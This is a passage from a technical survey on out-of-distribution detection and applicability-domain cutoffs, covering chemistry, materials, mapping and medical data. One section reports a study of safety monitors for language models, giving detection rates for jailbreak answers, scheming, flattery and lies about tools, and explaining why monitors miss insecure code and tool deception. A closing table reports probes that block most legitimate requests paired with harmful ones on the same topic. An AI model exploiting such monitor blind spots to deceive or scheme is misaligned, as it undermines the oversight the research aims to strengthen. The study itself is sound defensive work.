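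The sum of percentile ranks was the best of these three signals on the mixture and did about as well as a regression that Ren and colleagues had fitted to automatic quality scores. In translation, adding percentile ranks raised the correlation with an automatic quality measure from 0.286 for perplexity alone to 0.361. A developer who expects a mixture of sources therefore has good reason to combine the signals. On familiar texts alone, adding the OOD score brought practically no benefit.

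### Catching new kinds of misbehaviour in language models

Chatbot developers often add a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. A guard model may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called MOOD to test whether an anomaly score can detect the misbehaviour that guard models miss. Existing guard models were trained on most known kinds of misbehaviour, so the researchers trained their own on a dataset that left out seven kinds.

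They combined the guard model's score with one or two anomaly scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

The weight λ was the largest that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven new kinds had no influence on it. The cutoff was the 99th percentile of scores for familiar safe conversations, meaning 1% of them scored above it. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations each monitor caught using Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024.

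| Unsafe behaviour | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis score | With Mahalanobis score and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering jailbreaks (prompts that evade safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
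| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar kinds, like those in the training data | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks and scheming. In a second family of models, Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor combined with both anomaly scores caught an average of 36.7% over the same eight categories. A 32-billion-parameter guard model alone caught slightly less (36.0%), so a developer on a limited budget has good reason to add an anomaly score.

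But all the monitors missed nearly all the insecure code and most of the deception about tools. Flagging conversations at random would catch 1% at this cutoff, so 1.8% is hardly better. Feng and colleagues offer an explanation for each anomaly score's misses. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a lie that shows in only a few words barely changes it. The Mahalanobis score uses the guard model's own features, which can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, like the cat and dog features in Li and colleagues' experiment.

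Feng and colleagues also tested unusual but harmless inputs by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis score it flagged 98.4%, even though the same monitor caught almost none of the insecure code. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis score reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left the average detection of unsafe behaviour at 44.8%. This is encouraging, but someone has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are safe before adding them.

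More varied training data improved detection of some behaviours but not others. The researchers trained a small guard model on six of the seven new behaviours and tested it on the one left out. It caught 70.2% of the scheming conversations, compared with 36.1% for a combination of guard models each trained on only one of the six. For extreme flattery, training one model on all six lowered detection from 49.7% to 42.7%. Varied labels therefore can't replace an anomaly score, though neither approach worked well for lies about tools or insecure code.

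### When errors rise with the score

Mixing normal and OOD inputs can make error rates rise across the tiers even when the score doesn't predict errors on normal inputs. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 inputs are OOD, with 20 in the low tier, 30 in the medium tier and 50 in the high tier. Suppose the model gets every OOD input wrong, because they all belong to classes it wasn't trained on, and gets 10% of the normal inputs wrong in every tier.

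| Tier | Errors on normal inputs | Errors on OOD inputs | All inputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 940 | 20 | 9,425 | 10% |
| Medium | 40 | 30 | 426 | 16% |
| High | 10 | 50 | 149 | 40% |

These tiers are a good guide for finding unknown classes, but 88% of all the errors are in the low tier. If the 100 OOD inputs were instead familiar objects in unusual lighting, and the model recognised them as well as it recognises normal inputs, the error rate would be 10% in all three tiers.

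Errors plausibly rise with the anomaly score when most of the unusual inputs in actual use are ones the model can't handle, such as unknown classes or poorly covered kinds of text, and the score can detect them. Among normal inputs, errors plausibly rise with the score if the model makes more mistakes where it had few training examples, but not if most mistakes are close to a boundary between classes in a region full of training data. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which of these conditions hold.

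A benchmark also can't show whether unusual inputs tend to get wrong predictions in a particular system, because the experimenters choose the OOD inputs. When they choose inputs from unknown classes, every prediction on those inputs is wrong by design, so the test can't measure that tendency. They also choose how many OOD inputs to include, and in the example above that number determines the error rate of the high tier.

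Across all the combinations that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the category of OOD images explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%. The colour of a mark may also matter. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports separate results for ink marks on skin photographs in colours that resemble a lesion, such as red, and in colours that don't, such as green. A benchmark with only green ink could misrepresent how a detector handles red ink. Studies in chemistry, materials science and mapping take a more direct approach and measure how prediction error changes with distance from the training data.

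## Field studies of error by distance in chemistry, materials and mapping

Chemists who predict a molecule's properties from its structure have long had to say where their models apply. In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published guidelines for getting such models accepted by regulators. Under one guideline, developers should define the applicability domain, the region of inputs in which they expect the model's measured accuracy to hold. Many set a cutoff on the distance to the training data, which sorts predictions into two tiers, inside and outside the domain. Materials scientists and mapmakers use similar cutoffs. Most of these models predict a quantity, such as viscosity, so a prediction on an unfamiliar input can be off by a little or a lot, and researchers can measure how the error changes with distance.

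### Cutoffs from a mean and a standard deviation

Koutroumpa, Antoniou and colleagues (2025), in *Titania*, present a free web tool that predicts nine properties of small molecules, such as solubility and toxicity to cells. The tool shows a prediction in green if the molecule is inside the applicability domain and in red if it is outside. The cutoff is

threshold = d + Zσ

where d and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of distances between training molecules, and Z is 0.5 by default.

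A cutoff of this form doesn't fix the false alarm rate. The share of distances above it depends on how the distances are distributed:

| Distribution of the distances | Share above the mean plus 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over a range | 35.6% |
| Normal | 30.9% |
| Exponential (many short distances, a few long ones) | 22.3% |
| Unknown | anywhere from 0% to almost 80% |

A cutoff at the 90th percentile of the reference distances flags about 10% of similar inputs in every row.

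In Titania, even knowing the distribution of the distances in the formula wouldn't be enough to work out the rate. The tool computes d and σ from pairs of training molecules that are closer together than average, but it compares the threshold with a new molecule's distance to its nearest neighbour, which is usually much shorter than the distance between two random molecules. With 10,000 training molecules described by nine independent, normally distributed features, the threshold would be about 3.6, but a typical new molecule from the same source would be only about 1.2 from its nearest neighbour. Practically every such molecule would be green. Real features are correlated and clustered, so the actual rate could be quite different, and a developer would have to measure it on held-out molecules.

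Close neighbours can also have opposite labels. Titania predicted that omeprazole, a drug for acid reflux, passes from the blood into the brain, while two other tools predicted that it doesn't. The two training molecules closest to omeprazole differ only in the spatial arrangement of their atoms, yet just one of them passes into the brain.

### A percentile cutoff on 300 test compounds

Iwashita and Uesawa (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Transthyretin-Binding Activity*, use a percentile instead. Their model predicts how strongly a compound binds to transthyretin, a blood protein that can form harmful deposits in the heart. They trained it on 1,211 compounds and tested it on 300 others.

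A compound's applicability score depends on its average distance to its five nearest neighbours in the training set. The score is 0 if this average is above the interval that contains 95% of the training compounds' own averages, 1 if it is below the interval, and in between if it is inside. Of the 300 test compounds, 5 scored 0. About 7 or 8 would be expected if the interval leaves out 2.5% at each end.

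The root mean square error (RMSE), a typical error size that gives large errors extra weight, was 21.3 percentage points on all 300 compounds and 20.8 without the five outside compounds. These figures imply an RMSE of about 42 for those five, twice the overall value. That supports the cutoff, but five compounds are a very small sample. Removing them barely lowered the overall RMSE because they accounted for only about 7% of the total squared error. Stricter cutoffs generally lowered the error further, until so few compounds remained that the RMSE became unstable.

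Iwashita and Uesawa then applied the model to 934 compounds found in food. Of these, 171 (18%) were outside the domain, compared with 1.7% of the test compounds. The percentile correctly showed that many food compounds are unlike the training data, but the test set contained so few compounds that far away that it gives little idea of the errors to expect on those 171.

For their final shortlist, the researchers required an applicability of at least 0.4. They chose this value using 78 compounds from earlier laboratory studies of a related effect, the prevention of protein deposits. The rank correlation between prediction and effect was 0.602 for all 78 compounds and 0.621 for those above the cutoff, a small difference that is only weak evidence that the stricter cutoff helps.

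### Viscosity of 835 organic liquids

Ogbomo, Carman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods*, offer the most detailed test of distance tiers in chemistry. They collected data on 835 organic liquids with molecules of the size found in fuels and lubricants. Their best viscosity model combines many decision trees and has a typical error of a factor of 1.4 at 40 °C. They compared its errors with four signals that are available without knowing the true viscosity:

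- the Mahalanobis distance, using the 100 molecular features that matter most to the model
- the average distance to the five nearest training molecules, using the same features
- the average Tanimoto distance, which compares the structural fragments that molecules contain
- the disagreement between models trained on different parts of the data

The researchers first looked at the original liquids, predicting each molecule's viscosity with models that had not trained on it. They sorted the molecules by the percentile of each signal. For the Mahalanobis distance, the RMSE in the logarithm of viscosity rose from 0.20 in the lowest tenth to 0.59 in the top 5%, so a typical error grew from a factor of about 1.2 to a factor of about 1.8. Errors also rose towards the highest percentiles of the other signals, but by less. This set contained no foreign molecules, so the increase can't come from mixing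 them in.

The signals were much worse at ranking individual molecules, with rank correlations between signal and error of 0.27 to 0.42. Errors vary so widely within each group that the groups overlap. If the errors in the lowest and highest groups were normally distributed around zero with the RMSEs above, a random molecule from the highest group would have a larger error than one from the lowest only 79% of the time. For neighbouring groups, the figure would be close to 50%.

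#### Forty molecules from outside the training range

Ogbomo and colleagues then assembled 40 lubricants with measured viscosities that fell outside the training data. Twenty-one contained an element absent from the training molecules, such as nitrogen or sulphur, and the other 19 had viscosities above the training range. None of the signals ranked these 40 lubricants by error, and their correlations with error were between −0.15 and 0.15. The model was often accurate on the most distant molecules with new elements, and its largest errors were on very viscous molecules that had ordinary values on every signal.

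The cause is a known weakness of decision trees, which can't continue a trend beyond their training data. The highest training viscosity at 40 °C was 56.3 millipascal-seconds, and the model's predictions level off near that value. For the 18 molecules above it, the predictions were 34% to 88% too low. At 100 °C, where liquids are thinner, all but one of the 19 viscous molecules were within the training range, and the RMSE for this group fell from 1.25 to 0.60. The molecules have the same structures at both temperatures, so a distance between structures can't explain the drop in error.

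The researchers therefore flagged molecules with a predicted viscosity above the 90th percentile of the training values, as well as those with a signal above the 90th percentile. The table shows how many molecules each version of the flag caught at 40 °C.

| Signal | New elements, signal alone (of 21) | New elements, with prediction flag (of 21) | High viscosity, with prediction flag (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
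| Mahalanobis distance | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Tanimoto distance | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Model disagreement | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The Mahalanobis distance alone caught 34 of the 40, and the prediction flag caught the other six. Together they flagged 15% of the training molecules. The choice of distance made a large difference, even though every signal had its cutoff at the same percentile. The Tanimoto distance would have missed 16 of the 21 molecules with new elements.

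Across the training molecules and the 40 lubricants combined, the average error at 40 °C was 42% for flagged molecules and 24% for the rest. At 100 °C it was 37% and 18%. Errors rose gradually towards the edge of the domain, with no jump at the cutoff. About 120 of the roughly 800 training molecules (15%) were flagged, so they made up around three quarters of all flagged molecules. Ogbomo and colleagues call the combined rule exploratory because they devised and tested it on the same 40 molecules.

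### Cutoffs chosen from measured errors

A developer who has measured errors can use them to choose the cutoff. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, do this with a density score. Their method, kernel density estimation (KDE), places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps together. The score compares the density at a new input x with the highest density at any training point:

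d(x) = 1 − KDE(x) / max KDE

It is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where no bump reaches, and it is not a percentile.

To set the cutoff, the researchers collect predictions on held-out data, including whole clusters of similar materials that they left out of training. They call a prediction reliable if its error is smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. They then choose the cutoff on d with the best F1, where precision is the share of accepted predictions that are reliable and recall is the share of reliable predictions that are accepted. These are the results for one type of model, a random forest:

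| Data | Reliable before filtering | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Synthetic data | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Brittleness of irradiated steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Strength of steel | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

The filter worked very well for diffusion. In the last three rows, however, the cutoff with the best F1 accepted practically every prediction. The same happened in seven of the 20 combinations of data and model. A filter can accept everything and still have a high F1, which is 0.77 for the superconductors. In such cases, Schultz and colleagues recommend choosing a cutoff that reaches a required precision. The score was still informative in all 20 combinations, since average precision over all cutoffs was higher with the score than without it.

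Results were much better for groups. The researchers sorted the held-out predictions into ten groups by d and compared each group's RMSE with that of guessing the mean. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single cutoff perfectly separated the groups that did better than guessing the mean from the rest. They caution that a cutoff chosen on the same ten groups can overfit.

They also tested whether d can identify where a model's error bars are wrong. If error bars are accurate, the errors divided by the estimated uncertainties should follow a standard normal distribution. In nine of the 20 combinations, a single cutoff on d perfectly separated the groups with accurate error bars from those with inaccurate ones, but in two others d did worse than a naive baseline. Low density is therefore often, but not always, a reason to distrust the estimated uncertainty as well as the prediction.

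#### One distance, different models

The right cutoff depends on how much error the user can tolerate. When Schultz and colleagues reduced the acceptable error on the synthetic data to a quarter of its original value, the best cutoff moved from about 1.00 to 0.74 and precision stayed high, at 97%. When they reduced it to a hundredth, only 19% of the accepted predictions were reliable, so the density score is useful for flagging large errors but not for identifying very precise predictions.

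The error rate at a given distance also depends on the model. In *PROFIS*, Rybka, Danel and Podlewska (2025) trained a neural network and a support vector machine on the same data to predict whether a molecule binds strongly to a dopamine receptor. Both were right about 82% of the time. The researchers grouped test molecules by their distance to the three nearest training molecules. The neural network was wrong on more than half of the molecules only at distances above 0.15, while the support vector machine seemed unusable above 0.05. A tier covering distances from 0.05 to 0.15 would therefore have very different error rates for the two models, despite their similar overall accuracy.

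#### Screening 11 million surfaces

In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) applied the density method on a large scale. A surface's work function is the energy needed to remove an electron from it, and electronic devices often need materials with very low or very high values. The researchers trained a random forest on 58,332 simulated surfaces and used it to screen about 11 million more.

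They wanted only highly reliable predictions, so they placed the cutoff at d = 0.97, where the RMSE reaches about half the standard deviation of the data. About 10% of their validation points were unreliable by this standard, and the cutoff rejected roughly 94% of them. Fewer than 1% of the accepted points were unreliable. The cutoff kept about 95% of the 11 million surfaces.

As with viscosity, the model extrapolates poorly to extreme values. When Meng and colleagues trained it only on work functions between 2 and 10 electronvolts and tested it outside that range, the average error was 1.87 electronvolts, compared with 0.12 for new materials in general. This matters because the search is for extreme values. All training surfaces above 7 electronvolts fell outside the domain, so the filter discards the known surfaces with the highest work functions.

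The researchers ran detailed simulations of about 1,500 promising surfaces and confirmed 209 with work functions below 2 electronvolts and 227 above 6. For roughly four in five surfaces, the prediction and the simulation agreed within their stated uncertainties. But all of these surfaces had passed the cutoff, so nobody can tell how much worse the predictions are for the half a million rejected surfaces, or how many good candidates the filter removed, without simulating some of those too.

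### The area of applicability of a map

Mapmakers face the same problem when they use field samples from a few places to predict, for example, the number of plant species across a continent. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) measure how unfamiliar a location is with a dissimilarity index (DI). The index is based on the distance from the location to the nearest training sample, measured in environmental variables such as temperature and rainfall instead of kilometres. They give more weight to variables that matter more to the model, then divide the distance by the average distance between training samples.

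The area of applicability is the part of the map where the dissimilarity index (DI) is below a cutoff. Meyer and Pebesma define it as the area where the model's cross-validation error applies. Predictions inside it can still be poor if the model is poor everywhere.

To find the cutoff, they compute the DI of each training sample in a way that follows the cross-validation. The software measures the distance from each sample to the nearest one in a different fold (one of the parts into which the data are split). The 2020 preprint proposes the 95th percentile of the resulting DI values as the cutoff. In simulations with this cutoff, the error inside the area was comparable to the cross-validation error, which did not apply outside the area.

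The later software, the CAST package, instead sets the cutoff at the highest DI among the training samples after removing outliers. Its manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* by Meyer, Milà and colleagues, defines outliers as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile. Like the mean plus Zσ, this rule has no fixed false alarm rate. It would exclude about 0.35% of similar locations if the DI values were normally distributed and about 4.8% if they were exponentially distributed.

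The cutoff also depends on how the developer splits the data. If the samples are tightly clustered and the folds are random, almost every sample has a close neighbour in another fold. The cutoff is then very small, and much of the map falls outside the area. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, recommend choosing folds so that the distances between samples in different folds resemble those between the map locations and the training samples.

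#### Counting similar samples

The DI does not distinguish a location near one isolated sample from a location near a hundred. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training samples within the DI cutoff, which they call the local data point density. This is a density estimate with a flat kernel of fixed width. Locations outside the area of applicability have a count of zero.

The researchers tested both measures on an artificial map of Europe with 82,405 cells, where they knew the true value in every cell. They trained one random forest on 100 randomly placed samples and another on 100 samples in ten clusters. The errors outside the area are approximate values calculated from the other figures.

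| | Random samples | Clustered samples |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map outside the area | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Cross-validation RMSE | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| True RMSE outside the area | about 0.29 | about 0.40 |

With random samples, cross-validation understated the error on the whole map by half, because a tenth of the map was unlike any sample. It estimated the error inside the area about correctly. In both cases the error outside the area was at least five times the error inside, the clearest separation between two tiers in any of these studies.

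Within the area, the count predicted errors better than the DI. The researchers used cross-validation results to fit a curve predicting RMSE from each measure, then compared the predictions with the true RMSE of groups of cells. The DI explained 57% of the variation for random samples and 40% for clustered ones, while the count explained 74% and 71%. Cells with few similar samples had larger errors than cross-validation suggested, and cells with many had smaller errors.

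Schumacher and colleagues point out that their artificial map favours both measures. The value in each cell was an exact function of climate, so errors came almost entirely from gaps in the training data. In real maps, noise and missing variables also cause errors. In a real example, a model of plant species in South America explained only about half of the variation in cross-validation. Parts of the western Amazon had a low DI but few similar samples, so the count predicts larger errors there. No complete survey exists to confirm this.

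### What the fields agree on and what remains untested

Error rose with distance on average in chemistry, materials science and mapping, which supports tiers more consistently than the classifier benchmarks did. This is possibly because a model that predicts a quantity has no class boundaries, where many classification errors happen, so a lack of similar examples may explain more of its errors. But a distance score will miss the "activity cliffs" that Iwashita and Uesawa mention, where a tiny change to a molecule greatly changes how it binds.

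In these studies, distance also identifies groups with larger errors better than it ranks single predictions. The results for viscosity and work function show that a distance between inputs can miss cases where the true answer is outside the range of the training answers. Flagging predictions near the end of that range takes little computation and catches some of these cases.

The fields have not settled on a distance or a cutoff, and small test sets make it hard to choose. Even with a random sample and a rule fixed in advance, catching 40 out of 40 molecules would let a developer be 95% sure only that the detection rate is above about 93%. The researchers picked the 40 lubricants to represent two known problems, not at random, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method detects molecules that are unusual in some other way, such as a new arrangement of familiar elements.

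Random test sets have the opposite weakness, because they contain very few distant inputs. With the cutoff at the 97.5th percentile, a developer would need about 4,000 test compounds to get 100 outside the domain. Testing a sample of the inputs that a system has flagged would take far fewer measurements. For the transthyretin model, that would mean laboratory tests on some of the 171 food compounds outside its domain.

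## What happens to tiers when the reference data change

If a developer recomputes the tiers next year using new reference data from the same kind of input, some labels near the cutoffs will change by chance. If the inputs themselves have changed, the old cutoffs may flag far too many or far too few of them, and collecting more data from the old source won't help.

### Another sample from the same source

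A new reference sample moves the cutoffs by an amount that depends on the sample's size. It also moves the scores if the developer refits the scoring function. Lee and Kang call this movement in the scores verdict instability and measure it by T, the standard deviation of an input's score when they redraw the reference data. Their score is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the centre of all the data. For a fixed cutoff t, they give the chance that a label changes as Φ(−|s(x) − t| / T). This formula probably understates how often labels would change in practice, because the redraws all come from one sample and so centre on the current score. A fresh sample would add its own random error to the error already in the current score, so the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about √2 ·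 T. For a score one T from the cutoff, this raises the chance of a label change from 16% to about 24%. The developer would usually recompute the percentile cutoff as well, which can add to the change or cancel part of it. Lee and Kang don't compare the formula with a count of actual label changes.

#### What makes a score unstable

Lee and Kang also derive T directly, without any redraws:

T² ≈ uᵀ Σ_c u / n_c + penalty term

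Here c is the nearest class, n_c is its number of reference examples, Σ_c is the covariance of their features, and u is the direction from the class mean to the input. A mean computed from n_c examples has a random error with covariance Σ_c/n_c. An error directly towards or away from the input changes the distance by the same amount. A small sideways error hardly changes the distance, so only the spread of the class along u matters. The penalty term is zero for most inputs.

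For example, if the class has a standard deviation of 5 along u and 400 reference examples, T is 5/√400, or 0.25. With 100 examples it would be 0.5.

The formula has no constants to fit, and the share of variation in the measured T that it explained (R²) ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 on four image collections with between 3 and 1,000 classes. The lowest R² came from CIFAR-100, where about 8% of redraws changed which class mean was nearest. Correcting for these changes raised R² there to 0.92.

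Class size had a large effect on T. In DermaMNIST, a collection of skin photographs, the rarest of seven lesion types had 80 reference examples and the most common had 4,693. If the two types had equal spread, T would be almost eight times as large for the rarest. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, R² fell from 0.92 to 0.28. Rare lesions may differ from common ones in other ways, so they also fitted the same ImageNet classes twice, once with 400 examples and once with 50. The formula predicts that T will be 2.83 times as large with 50 examples as with 400, and the median increase was 2.73 times.

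Two inputs with the same percentile can therefore have very different chances of keeping their tier. A developer can calculate T from a single reference set and mark the labels that are only one or two T from a cutoff.

#### High scores and reproducible scores

Lee and Kang compared 11 common anomaly scores with T on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For nine of them, inputs with higher anomaly scores tended to have a smaller T on both datasets. More unusual inputs therefore tended to have more stable scores, the opposite of what one might expect. Foreign images tend to lie in directions where the classes vary little, and the formula gives a small T in those directions. The two exceptions measure how spread out the data are near the input.

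The researchers then tested the effect of abstaining on the inputs with the highest scores. They averaged T over the remaining inputs, for acceptance rates from 50% to 100%, and compared the result with abstaining at random. A positive difference means the remaining scores were less reproducible than under random abstention.

| Score used to abstain | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
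| Spread of neighbour distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| One minus highest class probability | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

Abstaining by Mahalanobis score was worse than abstaining at random on all three collections, but that doesn't make it a bad way to avoid errors. On CIFAR-100, it left 77% as many wrong predictions as random abstention, and abstaining by plain confidence left 33%. Abstaining by the spread of neighbour distances, which did best in the table, left 129%.

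The table doesn't show which tiers have unstable labels either, because T doesn't account for the distance to the cutoff. Suppose one input scores 2 units above the highest cutoff and has a T of 0.4, while another scores 0.1 units below a cutoff and has a T of 0.2. The first has the larger T, but its score is five T from the nearest cutoff, so it will almost certainly keep its label. The second has a 31% chance of changing, even by the more optimistic formula. A label needs a warning when its score is close to a cutoff, whichever tier it is in.

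The result for Mahalanobis tiers has two further limits. First, T always refers to Lee and Kang's own distance score, because they did not redraw the data behind each of the 11 scores. Second, the pattern depends on the network that supplies the features. On ImageNet, the correlation between the Mahalanobis score and T was −0.19 with their main network but nearly zero with two of the three others they tried.

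### When the inputs themselves change

Suppose the scores of in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 95th percentile cutoff is 1.64 and the 99th is 2.33. The same cutoffs flag many more inputs if a new camera raises every score by 0.5, and very few if it lowers every score by 0.5.

| Cutoff | Before the change | Scores half a standard deviation higher | Scores half a standard deviation lower |
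|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 3.4% | 0.24% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.02% |

The strictest cutoffs are off by the largest factor. A downward shift in scores is easier to overlook because an almost empty high-risk tier looks like good news.

A larger reference set can't correct this. In the collision data where Araz and Spannowsky found a false signal, the average score of ordinary events was only slightly higher in the new mass range than in the reference data (0.292 against 0.283). The 5% cutoff nevertheless flagged 8.7% of ordinary new events, whether the reference set had 100 events or 380,000.

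#### Why a fuller high tier may not mean more errors

Suppose two clinics send the same X-ray images to the same classifier. In one clinic, a certain kind of shadow nearly always means pneumonia, and 10% of the classifier's predictions are wrong. In the other, the shadow is often tuberculosis, and 20% are wrong. The images, scores, predictions and tiers are identical, so no calculation based on them can reveal the difference in error rates without the patients' actual diagnoses.

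Without new labels, a developer can estimate the new error rate by assuming covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between input and outcome has stayed the same. The developer then calculates the error rate on old labelled data, giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. But checking the assumption requires new labels.

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) show how the assumption can fail. They used records of 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model to predict readmission or death within a week of leaving intensive care, and a separate anomaly detector.

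The choice of reference hospital greatly affected the anomaly scores. When two detectors built on different hospitals' data scored the same patients, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.89. Much of the difference came from cardiac surgery patients. Maasstad, a hospital in Rotterdam, does not perform cardiac surgery. On patients from OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, the Maasstad and OLVG detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.48, which rose to 0.87 without the cardiac surgery patients. A patient recovering from heart surgery could therefore be in the low tier by OLVG's reference data and the high tier by Maasstad's.

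Dam and colleagues also looked at how well the models ranked patients at the third hospital, Amsterdam UMC, as the anomaly score increased. The hospital's own model got steadily worse. The models from elsewhere started lower but stayed roughly level up to the 99th percentile, above which all the models got worse. This supports a warning for the most extreme 1% of patients, but below that point the score was a useful guide to performance only for the hospital's own model.

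The largest error was in the predicted probabilities. Among cardiac surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC, 2.2% were readmitted or died, but the OLVG model predicted 8.5% on average. About half of OLVG's own patients had cardiac surgery, so this type of patient was not new to the model, and its predictions for OLVG's cardiac surgery patients were close (4.7% predicted, 4.3% observed). Dam and colleagues suggest that differences in surgical technique and local discharge procedures may explain the gap, which could be detected only from patient outcomes.

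### Weighting the reference data

If the assumption of covariate shift does hold, a developer can at least restore the false alarm rate without labels. The method gives each reference input a weight:

w(x) = density of x among new normal inputs / density of x among reference inputs

The weighted conformal p-value adds up weights where the ordinary one counts inputs:

p_w(x) = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over reference inputs scoring at or above s(x)] / [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over all reference inputs]

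If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary p-value.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 reference scans come from scanner A and 100 from scanner B, but the hospital now uses the two equally. Each A scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each B scan gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. A new B scan arrives, and 27 of the A scans and 20 of the B scans score at least as high. Its ordinary p-value is 48/1,001, or 0.048, which puts it in the medium tier of the running example. Its weighted p-value is

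(5 + 27 × 0.56 + 20 × 5) / (5 + 1,000) = 0.119

which puts it in the low tier. High scores are common on scanner B, so this one is less surprising now that B scans make up half of the total.

The method needs overlap, meaning every kind of input in the new setting must also have had a chance of appearing in the reference data. If the reference set had contained no B scans, there would have been none to give more weight. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that weighting can't correct for regions the reference data don't cover. It also can't help when the meaning of "normal" has changed.

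In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell reference inputs from new ones, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are. Weighting can also remove the kind of dependence between p-values that makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure valid, so a developer who wants to control the false discovery rate needs a different procedure.

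Araz and Spannowsky estimated weights for their collision data this way, using only the anomaly score to tell the two mass ranges apart. The share of ordinary events flagged at the 5% cutoff fell from 8.7% to 5.0%. The correction also made real signals harder to detect. When 1% of the new events were signal, the median p-value of a signal event rose from 0.049 to 0.087, so a typical signal event would have moved from the medium tier to the low tier.

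#### The cost in small samples

Weighting makes a reference set behave like a smaller one. A common measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the scanner example this is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360, so the 1,000 weighted scans are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones. The smallest possible p-value for a B scan is 5/1,005, or about 0.005, compared with 0.001 without weights.

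With a small reference set, this can empty the upper tiers. For example, with 45 A scans and 5 B scans, the smallest possible p-value for a new B scan is 5/55, or about 0.09, so even the strangest B scan goes in the low tier. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) call this "resolution collapse" in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*.

The usual remedy is to multiply the new input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the lower limit on the p-value but makes it partly random. For a B scan that scores above all 50 reference scans, the p-value could be anything from 0 to 0.09. Even if the scan and its score did not change, it would land in the high tier 11% of the time, the medium tier 44% and the low tier 45%. Randomised p-values may be acceptable for an average over many inputs, but they are hard to defend as the basis for labelling one patient's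 scan.

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested both versions on nine datasets with a target false discovery rate of 10%. They also tried a smoothed version, which fits a curve to the weighted reference scores. The clearest example is WDBC, a set of breast tumour measurements with 178 training examples. The table shows the share of anomalies found, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Type of p-value | Without weights | With weights |
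|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 0% |
| Randomised | 44% | 9% |
| Smoothed | 39% | 35% |

The results varied widely between splits, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers split the data at random, so there was no deliberate shift for the weights to correct. The losses therefore come mostly from weighting when it isn't needed. On Satellite, with about 2,200 training examples, weighting reduced the standard version's detection rate only from 25.9% to 24.9%. The smoothed version did best on small datasets, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

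### When no single cutoff works in the new setting

Weighting and re-ranking keep the score and change what it is compared with. That isn't enough if the score no longer separates the inputs that matter. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to judge whether a request is harmful. Unlike anomaly scores, the probes were trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. Their cutoff was a percentile of the scores for harmful requests, chosen so that about 95% of harmful requests would exceed it.

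Schwarz fixed a probe and a cutoff for each of five open language models, then applied them unchanged to 70 new pairs of requests. Each pair had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as spreading malware and analysing it after an attack.

| Test requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Broad collections | 94.4–97.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Pairs on the same topic | 94.3–100% | 68.6–98.6% |

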